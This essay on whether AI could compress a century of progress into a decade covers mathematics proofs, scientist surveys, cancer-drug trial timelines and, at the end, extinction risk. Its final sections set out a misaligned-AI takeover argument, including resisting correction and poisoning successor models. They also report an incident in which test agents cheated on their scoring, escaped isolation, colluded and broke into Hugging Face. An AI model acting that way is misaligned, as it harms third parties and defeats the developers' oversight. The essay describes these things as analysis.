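Robots might multiply faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a $100,000 robot replaces workers who earn $50,000 a year. It could work about five times as many hours as a person, so it would do $250,000 worth of work a year. Electricity and upkeep would cost perhaps $25,000 a year, so the robot would pay for itself in under six months. That return would last only while robots were scarce, since employers would pay less for robot labour as it became plentiful. The robots also have to be able to do the work, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk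 person".

Natural resources would not stop this growth soon. Solar panels on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much energy as people use today. The panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, roughly three times as much as geologists have found or expect to find in usable deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that better mining could extract copper from poorer rock, which contains far more of it, and that engineers may find substitutes.

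Within a single decade, the small starting size of automated industry is a bigger obstacle. If automated industry doubled every two and a half years, it would grow about 16-fold in ten years. Starting at 1% of the size of today's industry, it would reach only 16% by the end of the decade, too late to relieve most of the physical bottlenecks in research. Compressing a century of progress into a decade would therefore require either much faster doubling, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible, or large gains from existing laboratories and factories.

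### Mathematics as the test case

Mathematics needs no laboratories, specialised materials or factories, so it shows what AI can do with almost no physical constraints. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and mathematicians did not prove it in three dimensions until 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* dates the proof to 18 October and says that a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day.

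On 26 October, OpenAI released another computer-checked AI proof, which shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof solves half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November.

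These results are strong evidence for the first half of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. AI has now solved problems that defeated the best human specialists for decades, so it can evidently help with more than routine work. The results are much weaker evidence about fields that depend on experiments. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but finding out whether a new alloy will crack after twenty years in a bridge requires physical tests. Physicists had also used Yang–Mills theory successfully for decades before anyone proved that it was well defined, so the proof gave them a firmer foundation but no new technology.

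Even in mathematics, some work still went at human speed. A committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November, weeks after a computer had checked it. The committee, which included Michael Douglas and David Gross, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof depends on.

Mathematical skill carries over to other sciences, though unevenly. The physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes in *Claude-shaped science* how he stopped pushing Anthropic's Claude towards his own problems and let it look for ones that suited it. This led him to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections Claude made to these fields were often correct but uninteresting until experts steered the work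 towards questions they cared about.

Whether advances in theory alone could add up to a century of progress in a decade depends partly on how progress is defined. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance enough to produce a century's worth overall, even with no progress in medicine or particle physics. Suppose theoretical work made up a tenth of all progress and became a hundred times as fast, while everything else continued at its current pace. The average pace would be almost 11 times today's, but engines and medicines would improve no faster than they do now.

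Simple averages across fields can mislead, because a field that becomes extremely productive may shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, the standard example, once employed a large part of the American workforce and now accounts for less than 1% of the country's output. A large number of new theorems could lose value in the same way if engineers could not use them.

### What working scientists report

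Research in other sciences already shows signs of the bottleneck. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Nearly half used AI every day, and they reported saving an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. On a 40-hour week, that would make them about 1.2 times as fast. They also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI had made it easier to come up with ideas but laboratories could not test them any faster.

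Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combines 207,000 research sessions with an economic model to examine how much further this could go. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) reports that today's AI, if scientists used it fully, could take over 27% to 52% of the hours researchers spend on a new study. Output in statistics and computer science would roughly double. If AI automated every non-physical step, output in those two fields would rise at most 15 to 16 times, according to a summary on the forum PyTorchKR (2026).

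If about 6% of the work stays at its old pace, the bottleneck formula gives a sixteenfold speedup. Statistics and computer science would therefore exceed the tenfold speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, but not by much, even though they need far less physical work than most sciences. Anthropic's economists present these numbers as scenarios, not forecasts.

Scientists mostly expect a smaller speedup. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, published on 16 November 2026, reports that 98% of surveyed scientists expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. They were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 72% of the 250 who answered expected AI to bring it forward by at least three years, and 21.6% by seven to ten years.

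If the discovery would otherwise take ten years, making it three years sooner means going about 1.4 times as fast, and seven years sooner means about 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would bring it forward by nine years, so at most about a fifth of the respondents expected a speed-up that large.

The survey measures only expectations, so it cannot show that AI has made any discovery happen sooner. The respondents had applied for free access to ChatGPT and then chosen to answer questions about AI, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most scientists. They estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. Xu (2026), writing for the Chinese site ScienceNet, reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such figures because people are bad at judging their own productivity, and he thinks AI enthusiasts are worse at it. About 45% of the respondents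 also said that AI's answers were less valuable because they needed checking or correcting.

In their report on the survey, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) warn that speeding up some tasks may do little to speed up science as a whole if other essential tasks remain slow.

### AI as normal technology

Even if AI did produce a century's worth of inventions in ten years, people might need much longer to put them to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known case against a sudden transformation. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact", they write (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

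In slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates three stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as an AI code editor. During diffusion, individuals first try the products, then habits and organisations slowly change to make full use of them. Each stage has its own pace, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the other two.

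The electrification of factories shows why diffusion can take so long. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and organisations there have good reasons to be careful. They also put little weight on test scores, since a model that does well on an exam may still be too unreliable for a useful product.

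Narayanan and Kapoor have held to this view as AI has improved. They argued in May 2025 that no level of capability will lead to sudden impacts, and in June 2026 that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. In August 2026 they concluded from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, which is the first step in the chain. Two case studies are limited evidence, though, and the conclusion doesn't rule out that agents will improve. In an earlier essay, they asked whether AI could even slow science down by increasing the amount of research produced without increasing progress.

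Their critics think the comparison with older technologies fails. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Scott Alexander had already published a similar reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. People's wish for the essay to be true is not evidence against it, but there are better reasons to doubt it. AI reaches users over the internet, without new power lines or roads, which helps explain how nearly half of the scientists in Google's survey came to use it daily within a few years. AI can also do some of the work of adoption itself, such as adapting software to a particular firm. And an AI company can use its own systems in research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

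MacAskill and Moorhouse add that competition would push countries to remove obstacles. If one country waived its permit rules and its industry doubled every few years, that country would soon have most of the world's industry, and others would face heavy pressure to follow. This argument is stronger for factories and weapons than for medicines or schools, where a country gains little by moving faster than its citizens will accept.

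The two sides also partly mean different things by "a century of progress". Laboratories and data centres could produce a century of discoveries while daily life changed slowly. But MacAskill and Moorhouse measure theirs by productivity, which rises only when businesses use new technology, so slow adoption is an objection to their central claim.

They answer that a lag of a few years would delay the decade of rapid progress without cancelling it. That is correct if every invention takes the same time to spread. With a 20-year lag, for example, ten years of inventions would still reach the public over ten years, starting 20 years later. But if organisations can absorb only so many changes at once, inventions would have to wait their turn, and the century of progress would be spread over several decades. A hospital that needs two years to retrain its staff for one new system cannot take on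 ten in that time.

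## Could it cure most cancers, and how soon?

Unlike mathematicians, cancer researchers have to wait for cells and animals to grow, deal with patients who respond differently to the same drug, and give regulators proof from human trials. Amodei still expects AI to eliminate most cancer within five to ten years of becoming smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. AI might well speed up the search for new drugs enough for that, but whether patients would benefit within ten years depends mostly on how long human trials take and how many each cure needs.

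### What a cure would mean

"Cancer" covers over 200 diseases, each affecting a different combination of cells and organs, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (August 2026). Even cancers of the same organ can need different drugs. For example, some breast tumours make too much of a protein called HER2. The drug trastuzumab, which blocks HER2, lets women with these tumours live far longer but is useless against breast cancers without the excess protein, according to *Cancer has a surprising amount of detail*. Curing most cancers would therefore take many separate treatments.

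Defeating a cancer can also mean preventing it, curing it or controlling it. A vaccine against human papillomavirus prevents most cervical cancers. Chemotherapy cures most testicular cancers. Daily pills let most people with chronic myeloid leukaemia live almost as long as anyone else, but many have to take them for life. All of these reduce deaths, but only prevention reduces the number of people who get cancer. Some official goals are to manage the disease. In October 2025, Fortune reported that the United States had bet $1 billion on AI supercomputers turning most cancers into "manageable conditions" within eight years.

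Cancer kills close to 10 million people a year worldwide, and doctors diagnose about 20.6 million new cases, according to WHO (2026). *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026), the American Cancer Society's annual report, projects about 2.1 million new cases and 626,140 deaths in the United States this year. The five-year survival rate there is 70%, up from 63% in the mid-1990s, but only 35% for cancer that has already spread to distant parts of the body. These rates compare patients' survival with that of similar people who do not have cancer.

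Some cancers return after five years, so surviving that long does not always mean being cured. Earlier diagnosis can also raise the five-year survival rate without anyone living longer, because the five years start sooner. Death rates are not distorted in this way, and they have also fallen. The same report estimates that the decline since 1991 has averted 4.8 million American deaths, largely because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Many more deaths could be prevented without any new discovery, because nearly half of cancer deaths worldwide are potentially avoidable through changes in risk factors, according to the American Cancer Society.

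### Why Amodei expects so much

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) writes that reductions of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases "seem possible". He thinks some rare, difficult cancers might remain. At current rates, a 95% reduction would leave about 31,000 cancer deaths a year in the United States.

He counts the five to ten years from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and works for days or weeks without supervision. It runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

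Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into those five to ten years. He argues that this could be enough for cancer because death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which he says puts humanity on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100, which only partly supports his claim. A 95% reduction would take about 148 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of the existing trend to achieve it.

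The trend is also in deaths, but he predicts an equally large fall in new cases. In the United States, prostate and pancreatic cancer are becoming more common, according to the American Cancer Society's *People are now living longer after a cancer diagnosis*. Deaths also fell partly because people gave up smoking, which an AI biologist cannot speed up by running more experiments.

Amodei's main argument starts from his estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells, reprogram them to attack the cancer, and put them back. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

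He gives several reasons. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

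CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks, because some of the 25 years was a wait for data that greater intelligence might not have shortened. Biologists didn't work out what the bacterial sequences were for until the mid-2000s, after databases held enough virus genomes to compare them with. Regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment in late 2023, eleven years after researchers showed how to use CRISPR as an editing tool. Even if AI made ten such discoveries in its first year, patients might still wait a long time for the medicines.

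### The limits he concedes

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He accepts that developing a cancer cure may take some minimum time however intelligent the researcher is, so he is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of biological progress in one year.

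He also thinks AI would gradually find ways around these limits, for example by inventing lab tests that replace experiments on live animals. The AI he describes is a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, invents instruments, and directs robots or human assistants, and he rejects the common view that AI can only analyse existing data.

He argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug with a large, obvious benefit would need far less testing. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He concludes that a drug might take about one year from start to finish.

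COVID vaccines could be tested faster than most cancer drugs. The virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months to show that the vaccines worked. Many cancers take years to come back after treatment, so trials that measure relapses in those cancers take years.

### What he has written since

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He warned that without reform, AI would overload the system with new drugs. He also wrote that powerful AI was likely if current trends lasted another year or two. If it arrived then, his five to ten years would end between 2032 and 2038.

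Two months later, in a post quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer was "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people found it deceptive. He added that "actually curing cancer" would win back trust. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

By November he had repeated the promise in a video for investors as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade". The investors had a financial reason to want this to be true. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. The remark was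 also less careful than the 2024 essay, in which he expected some cancers to persist and warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very difficult to reverse.

### From target to approval

The breast cancer drug trastuzumab shows where AI could save time. Dennis Slamon, a cancer doctor, found from patient records that women whose tumours made too much of the protein HER2 did worse. A chance conversation with another researcher led to the idea of a drug that would block the protein. An AI system that had read all the relevant papers and records could have had the idea without that conversation, but the drug would still have needed the trials in patients that Slamon led in the 1990s.

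This table breaks the process into stages. The durations are illustrative round numbers, though the eight years from the first human trial to approval roughly match Amodei's figure.

| Stage | Time today | With powerful AI | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target, such as HER2 | 2 years | Almost none | Thinking and existing data |
| Design a drug | 2 years | Almost none | Thinking and quick tests in cells |
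| Test it in animals | 1 year | 6 months | Animal biology |
| Phase 1: find a safe dose in people | 1.5 years | 1 year | Recruitment, side effects |
| Phase 2: look for signs that it works | 2.5 years | 2 years | Recruitment, tumour response |
| Phase 3: compare it with standard treatment | 3 years | 2.5 years | Recruitment, relapses and deaths |
| Regulatory review | 1 year | 6 months | Officials and rules |
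| Total | 13 years | 6.5 years | |

Making discovery instant without changing anything else would cut the total from 13 years to nine, so the process would be only about 1.4 times as fast. In the example, the total falls to 6.5 years because every later stage is shortened too. To shorten those stages, Amodei suggests that AI could predict which drugs are toxic, which would reduce the need for animal tests, and choose doses more accurately. He also suggests comparing treated patients with a simulated control group built from data, so that researchers would have to recruit fewer people.

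Better drugs would also fail less often. Suppose one in 20 drugs that enter human trials wins approval today and AI raises that to one in four. The same number of trials would produce five times as many approved drugs, but each successful drug would still take 6.5 years.

A higher success rate makes success on the first attempt more likely, especially if researchers test several drugs at once. If ten drugs each had an independent one-in-four chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 94%. But the failures may have a common cause. If all ten drugs block a protein that turns out not to matter in patients, all ten will fail, and researchers will need to start again with a better theory.

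### How many tries fit into ten years

Researchers usually get their first good evidence of whether a cancer drug works from Phase 2. In the example with AI, that evidence comes 3.5 years after the drug is designed. If the first drug fails, researchers can use the results to design a second, which would need another 6.5 years to reach approval and so would arrive in year ten.

The next table shows how the wait grows if researchers need what they learn from each failure to make the next attempt. Every column assumes that discovery is almost instant.

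| Rounds of human testing needed | Trials at today's speed | Modestly shorter trials | One year per drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 years | 6.5 years | 1 year |
| 2 | 14 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 19 years | 13.5 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 24 years | 17 years | 4 years |

Amodei says that drugs would need only "a few tries". If each trial took one year, as he assumes, four tries would easily fit into a decade. If trials were only modestly shorter than today's, two tries would fit, and cancers that needed three or four would take 13.5 to 17 years. On these assumptions, AI could cure some cancers within ten years of becoming powerful enough, but most cancers would probably take longer unless trials became much faster.

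Early trials could help a great deal if a blood test for tumour DNA reliably showed, within a year of a drug's design, whether the drug was working. Researchers could then complete three early rounds of testing in three years, and a fourth drug could win approval after nine and a half years. It would be hard to establish that the blood test predicts whether patients live longer.

### Why proof takes years

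Amodei is right that very effective drugs need smaller trials. Statisticians often plan a cancer trial by calculating how many deaths they must observe to distinguish a real benefit from luck. For two equal groups, with the usual 5% limit on false positives and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate formula is:

deaths needed = 31.4 / (ln h)²

Here h is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A drug that cuts the death rate by 20% has an h of 0.8, and the trial needs about 630 deaths. A drug that halves the rate needs about 65, and one that cuts it by 80% needs about a dozen.

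How long a trial takes to record 65 deaths or relapses depends on the cancer. If a drug halves the death rate in an aggressive cancer that kills half of untreated patients within a year, a trial with 300 patients would record 65 deaths about six months after everyone had joined. If a drug halves relapses in an early-stage cancer that returns in only 2% of patients a year, a trial with 1,000 patients would record about 15 relapses a year and would need more than four years to reach 65. Researchers could get there sooner with 4,000 patients, but recruiting that many would take longer.

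Even then, the trial would not have shown that the drug cures anyone. A drug that delays relapses by three years can look the same in the first year as one that prevents them. If the standard for a cure is five years without cancer, the last patients would reach it 7.5 years after the drug was designed: six months of animal tests, a year of Phase 1, a year to recruit patients for the main trial and five years of follow-up. If researchers waited for that result before designing an improved version, they would learn in year 15 whether the new version was a cure.

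Patients would not have to wait that long for treatment. Regulators already grant some cancer drugs early approval based on evidence such as shrinking tumours, and then require further trials. However, some drugs approved this way have turned out not to extend life. AI could therefore produce real cures within a decade, but doctors could not yet be confident that they were cures.

Proving that a drug prevents cancer takes even longer. Amodei is especially excited about drugs that would stop cancers at their earliest stage, and his predicted 95% fall in new cases would depend on some kind of prevention. Trials would have to follow healthy volunteers, most of whom would never have developed the cancer even without the drug. The drug would also have to be safer, because healthy people have less to gain from it.

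### How AI-discovered drugs have done so far

As of August 2026, no drug publicly described as AI-discovered had reached the market, according to Transformer, although investors and companies put over $70 billion into integrating AI into the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. Machine learning helped develop Moderna's cancer vaccine, which made headlines that month. But the vaccine was already in human trials before ChatGPT launched, so it is weak evidence of what newer AI systems can do.

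Early trial results suggest that AI is better at designing safe molecules than at choosing the right biological target. In a 2024 count by Jayatunga and colleagues, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (88%) had succeeded in Phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate of roughly 40% to 65%. In Phase 2, where drugs have to show signs of working, four of ten had succeeded, which is about average. Ten drugs are too few to establish a success rate, and AI has improved a great deal since these drugs were designed.

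The best-known success is rentosertib, a lung disease drug for which AI helped choose the target and design the molecule. In 2025, the company Insilico Medicine published a trial of the drug in 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The trial was small and mainly tested safety. Insilico took about 18 months to find the candidate drug, but more than four years to test it and publish these results.

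AI companies have since moved into laboratory work. Park (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that Anthropic has bought biotech start-ups, begun its own drug discovery and opened a laboratory in San Francisco. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* that scientists using Claude Code made components of a cancer therapy 70% smaller and increased cell activity tenfold. These results are encouraging, but many treatments that look good in the laboratory do not help patients.

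Some of the time savings are in paperwork. Constantin reports that Anthropic's founders told investors its AI could cut the time to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". Saving three months would shorten a 13-year process by about 2%.

Regulators have started to adapt, but none of their steps so far would make trials as short as Amodei expects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a pilot programme to test AI tools in early-phase trials, according to Delaney, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The FDA has also begun to issue guidance on companies' use of AI to support decisions about drug development. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2026) supports this approach but stresses that even a sophisticated prediction from a model is not evidence that a drug will help patients.

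### Is intelligence what cancer research lacks?

Emilia Javorsky, a doctor who has founded start-ups and run clinical trials, thinks AI companies are wrong about what holds back medical research. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that AI does best where the rules are complete and feedback is instant, as in chess, while medicine has incomplete information and results that can take years to appear. She thinks the obstacles are missing data, the complexity of biology, regulation and bad incentives, and that the world already has more brilliant scientists than it puts to good use.

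Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he was diagnosed, the five-year survival rate was about 20%, and 14 years later it was 21.9%. She also points out that the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion was only 1.3% of what she expected private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. She would rather spend more on using existing AI for specific problems such as predicting toxicity and running trials efficiently.

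Her claim that the rapid growth of medical knowledge has not significantly reduced cancer mortality conflicts with the American Cancer Society's estimate that 4.8 million deaths have been averted. She could reply that much of this reduction came from less smoking and earlier detection, which did not require new drugs. But better treatment also contributed, and survival has improved even for cancers that have spread.

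Javorsky's comparison between growing knowledge and growing intelligence is also imperfect. More published papers can make research harder because no one can read them all, but an AI system that could read and connect them all would not have that limit. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so she has a stake in the debate, as Amodei does.

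The data problem is harder to dismiss. AlphaFold's predictions have doubled the number of proteins that drug researchers could target, according to Cancer Research UK's *Has AI solved drug discovery?* (2026). But AlphaFold learned from a collection of measured proteins, and nothing like it exists for cancer. Transformer explains why one would be difficult to build. A biopsy shows a tumour at a single moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers cannot watch the same cells evolve. Old laboratory records often leave out important details. The chemist Derek Lowe says no one knows whether the existing data can even be cleaned up.

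Fidji Simo, co-founder of the biotech company ChronicleBio, is more hopeful about cancer in particular. She agrees that the right data are often the bigger bottleneck, but notes that decades of investment have produced large cancer datasets on genes, tissue samples, scans and patient outcomes (Webull, *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*). A major difficulty is that most of this work still happens "lab by lab", as the World Economic Forum (2026) puts it. AI could help combine these datasets, but it cannot recover data that were never collected.

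AI could also direct robots to collect new data. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology, where researchers constantly adjust to faint signals and handle live animals. More intelligence would help engineers build better robots, but that could take years.

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, gives the most direct reply to Amodei. He had suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials would take one year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo calls this common view flawed in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. A better drug does not by itself help a hospital recruit patients or speed up the other steps of a trial. Researchers still have to wait five years to find out whether patients stay free of cancer for that long. She wants more and faster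 early trials in people, which would also let researchers learn from more rounds of testing. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* supports her claim that clinical development, more than laboratory discovery, has driven up the cost of new drugs.

One reader replied to Teslo on Asimov Press that she was imagining today's narrow AI tools. An AI system smarter than the best researchers might test drugs on accurate simulations or on organs grown from a patient's own cells. If those tests gave answers 100 times as fast as clinical trials and almost always predicted what happened in people, the number of rounds of testing in a decade would no longer be a serious limit. This is the best argument for Amodei's timetable. But researchers would first have to check the tests' predictions against results from human trials, which take years to collect. The first cures would probably still have to go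 through slow trials, but later ones could arrive much faster.

Cures also have to reach patients. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), Javorsky worries, among other things, that treatments could bankrupt the people who need them. Amodei counters that successful medicines, unlike many other technologies, generally do get used. That is true of medicine as a whole, but CAR-T therapy can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per patient and requires specialised hospitals. A cure like that would reduce deaths in rich countries long before it reduced them in poor ones.

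Even if trials stayed slow, medicine could still advance enormously, because AI could take decades off the search for a cure, more than the years that trials add. In a comment exchange under *The costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer accepts that such bottlenecks would slow medicine down but thinks it could still jump forward by a century. Suppose human researchers would not have designed a particular cure until 2080, and AI made the first attempt in 2030. If it took three rounds of trials at today's speed to get the drug right, patients would have it in 2049.

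## How could it lead to human extinction?

An intelligence explosion could lead to human extinction in two ways. Misaligned AI could take control and then kill people, or change the world so much that they cannot survive. Alternatively, people could stay in control of AI but use it to design weapons that could kill everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI takeover and new weapons as separate challenges, and reject the common view that everything depends on whether AI is misaligned. AI that always did what its users wanted would remove the danger of a takeover, but it could increase the danger from weapons, since some users might want such weapons.

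### How misaligned AI could take control

The argument for a takeover has five steps:

1. Training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose.
2. People oversee AI research less closely as AI does more of it.
3. Flawed systems pass their flaws on to the systems they help build.
4. The systems become able to resist correction.
5. People die, either because the systems kill them on purpose or as a side effect of something else.

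The way companies make AI is the reason to expect it to have goals that nobody chose. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but an automatic process creates a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model does well on its training tasks. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Training also strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, which may not be what the developers wanted. If a model can get full marks either by writing a good program or by exploiting a flaw in the test that checks it, training will reinforce both.

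An AI can have a "goal" in this sense without having feelings. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement by the research group formerly called the Singularity Institute, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which keeps looking for ways to win whatever its opponent does. Companies want similar persistence from AI that carries out long projects. MIRI compares training to natural selection, which favoured people who ate nourishing food but left them with a taste for sugar and fat that served them well until they could manufacture junk food. MIRI expects the goals of AI systems to depart from their developers' intentions in a similar way once the systems have new options.

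The comparison with evolution has limits. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that no engineer paused evolution to run tests and make changes. Collier adds in *More Was Possible* that today's models learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and that openly hostile behaviour has become very rare in chatbots with hundreds of millions of users. There would also be much less to fear if companies could build AI that answered questions brilliantly but had no long-term goals. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says most of the intelligent disagreement is about this point. But companies are spending billions of dollars on agents that act independently, so they are not aiming for such a limited system.

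Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research themselves, they could have fewer chances to notice problems and lose the expertise to fix them. A researcher who writes training code by hand may notice an odd result that they would miss if they only read a summary from a team of AI agents. Competition pushes companies to hand more of the research to AI because every human check slows the work. Still, a company could let AI write all the code and have people examine each new model before using it for research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring outside experts to evaluate AI systems at that stage.

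Without such checks, a misaligned system could "poison" its successors, as Chan and colleagues put it. It could do this deliberately, by choosing training data that gives the next model the same goals, or by accident. For example, if a model that tends to cheat writes the tests for the next model, the tests may miss the same kind of cheating.

An explosion would involve many rounds of improvement, so small risks would add up. Suppose each new generation had a 2% chance of introducing a serious, undetected flaw. The chance of at least one such flaw would be 18% after ten generations and 45% after thirty. This assumes that flaws persist, but good safety research could make each generation better than the last. Developers could also check new models with older, more trusted ones, or with another company's models, which are less likely to have the same flaw.

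A flawed system is much more dangerous if people cannot correct it. MIRI argues that resisting correction would help with almost any goal. A system cannot finish its work after someone switches it off, and it will stop pursuing its old goal if someone gives it a new one. It would therefore have a reason to prevent both, even without a survival instinct. But to succeed, it would have to hide what it was doing, run somewhere its developers could not reach, or become so useful that nobody was willing to turn it off.

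Developers might prevent this by training systems to accept correction even when it interferes with a task. Kraus suggests they could also use cheap, fast models to read everything a more powerful system writes and look for signs of plotting. MacAskill has argued that a misaligned system might be too risk-averse to attempt a takeover. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger (2025) answers on behalf of MIRI that leaving people in charge is also risky for such a system, since they could build a rival to it.

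After a takeover, the system might kill people on purpose because they could switch it off. Or it might kill them as a side effect, just as people have driven many animals to extinction without disliking them. The Argument's examples include the system using up the oxygen in the atmosphere and running machines that give off too much heat.

This last step has the least evidence, because nothing like it has ever happened. It would fail if the system cared about people even slightly and could spare them without giving up much. The system might also need people for a while. Power stations, mines and chip factories depend on human workers, so a system that killed everyone before robots could do those jobs would soon run out of electricity. That would be a reason to wait, but not to spare people for good. Collier notes that AI safety advocates broadly agree that a superintelligence could take over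 and would be inclined to, but disagree more about whether extinction would follow. People might instead survive without any say over their future.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious publicly known case of AI agents acting against their developers' intentions happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. It ran the tests in isolated environments, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. But some of the agents got onto the internet and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network, again without being told to.

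OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published theirs in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

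The agents were trying to get a good score. Many had impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. The agents soon got the answers by cheating, but they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool the scoring program. The program never checked this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

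This is strong evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody chose. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training had then reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the July tests.

The agents also took on goals from one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. One wrote that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a message giving it permission. But others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

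Human oversight also failed, even though people were still running the research. A team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised messages and internet use in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what had happened. The company already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

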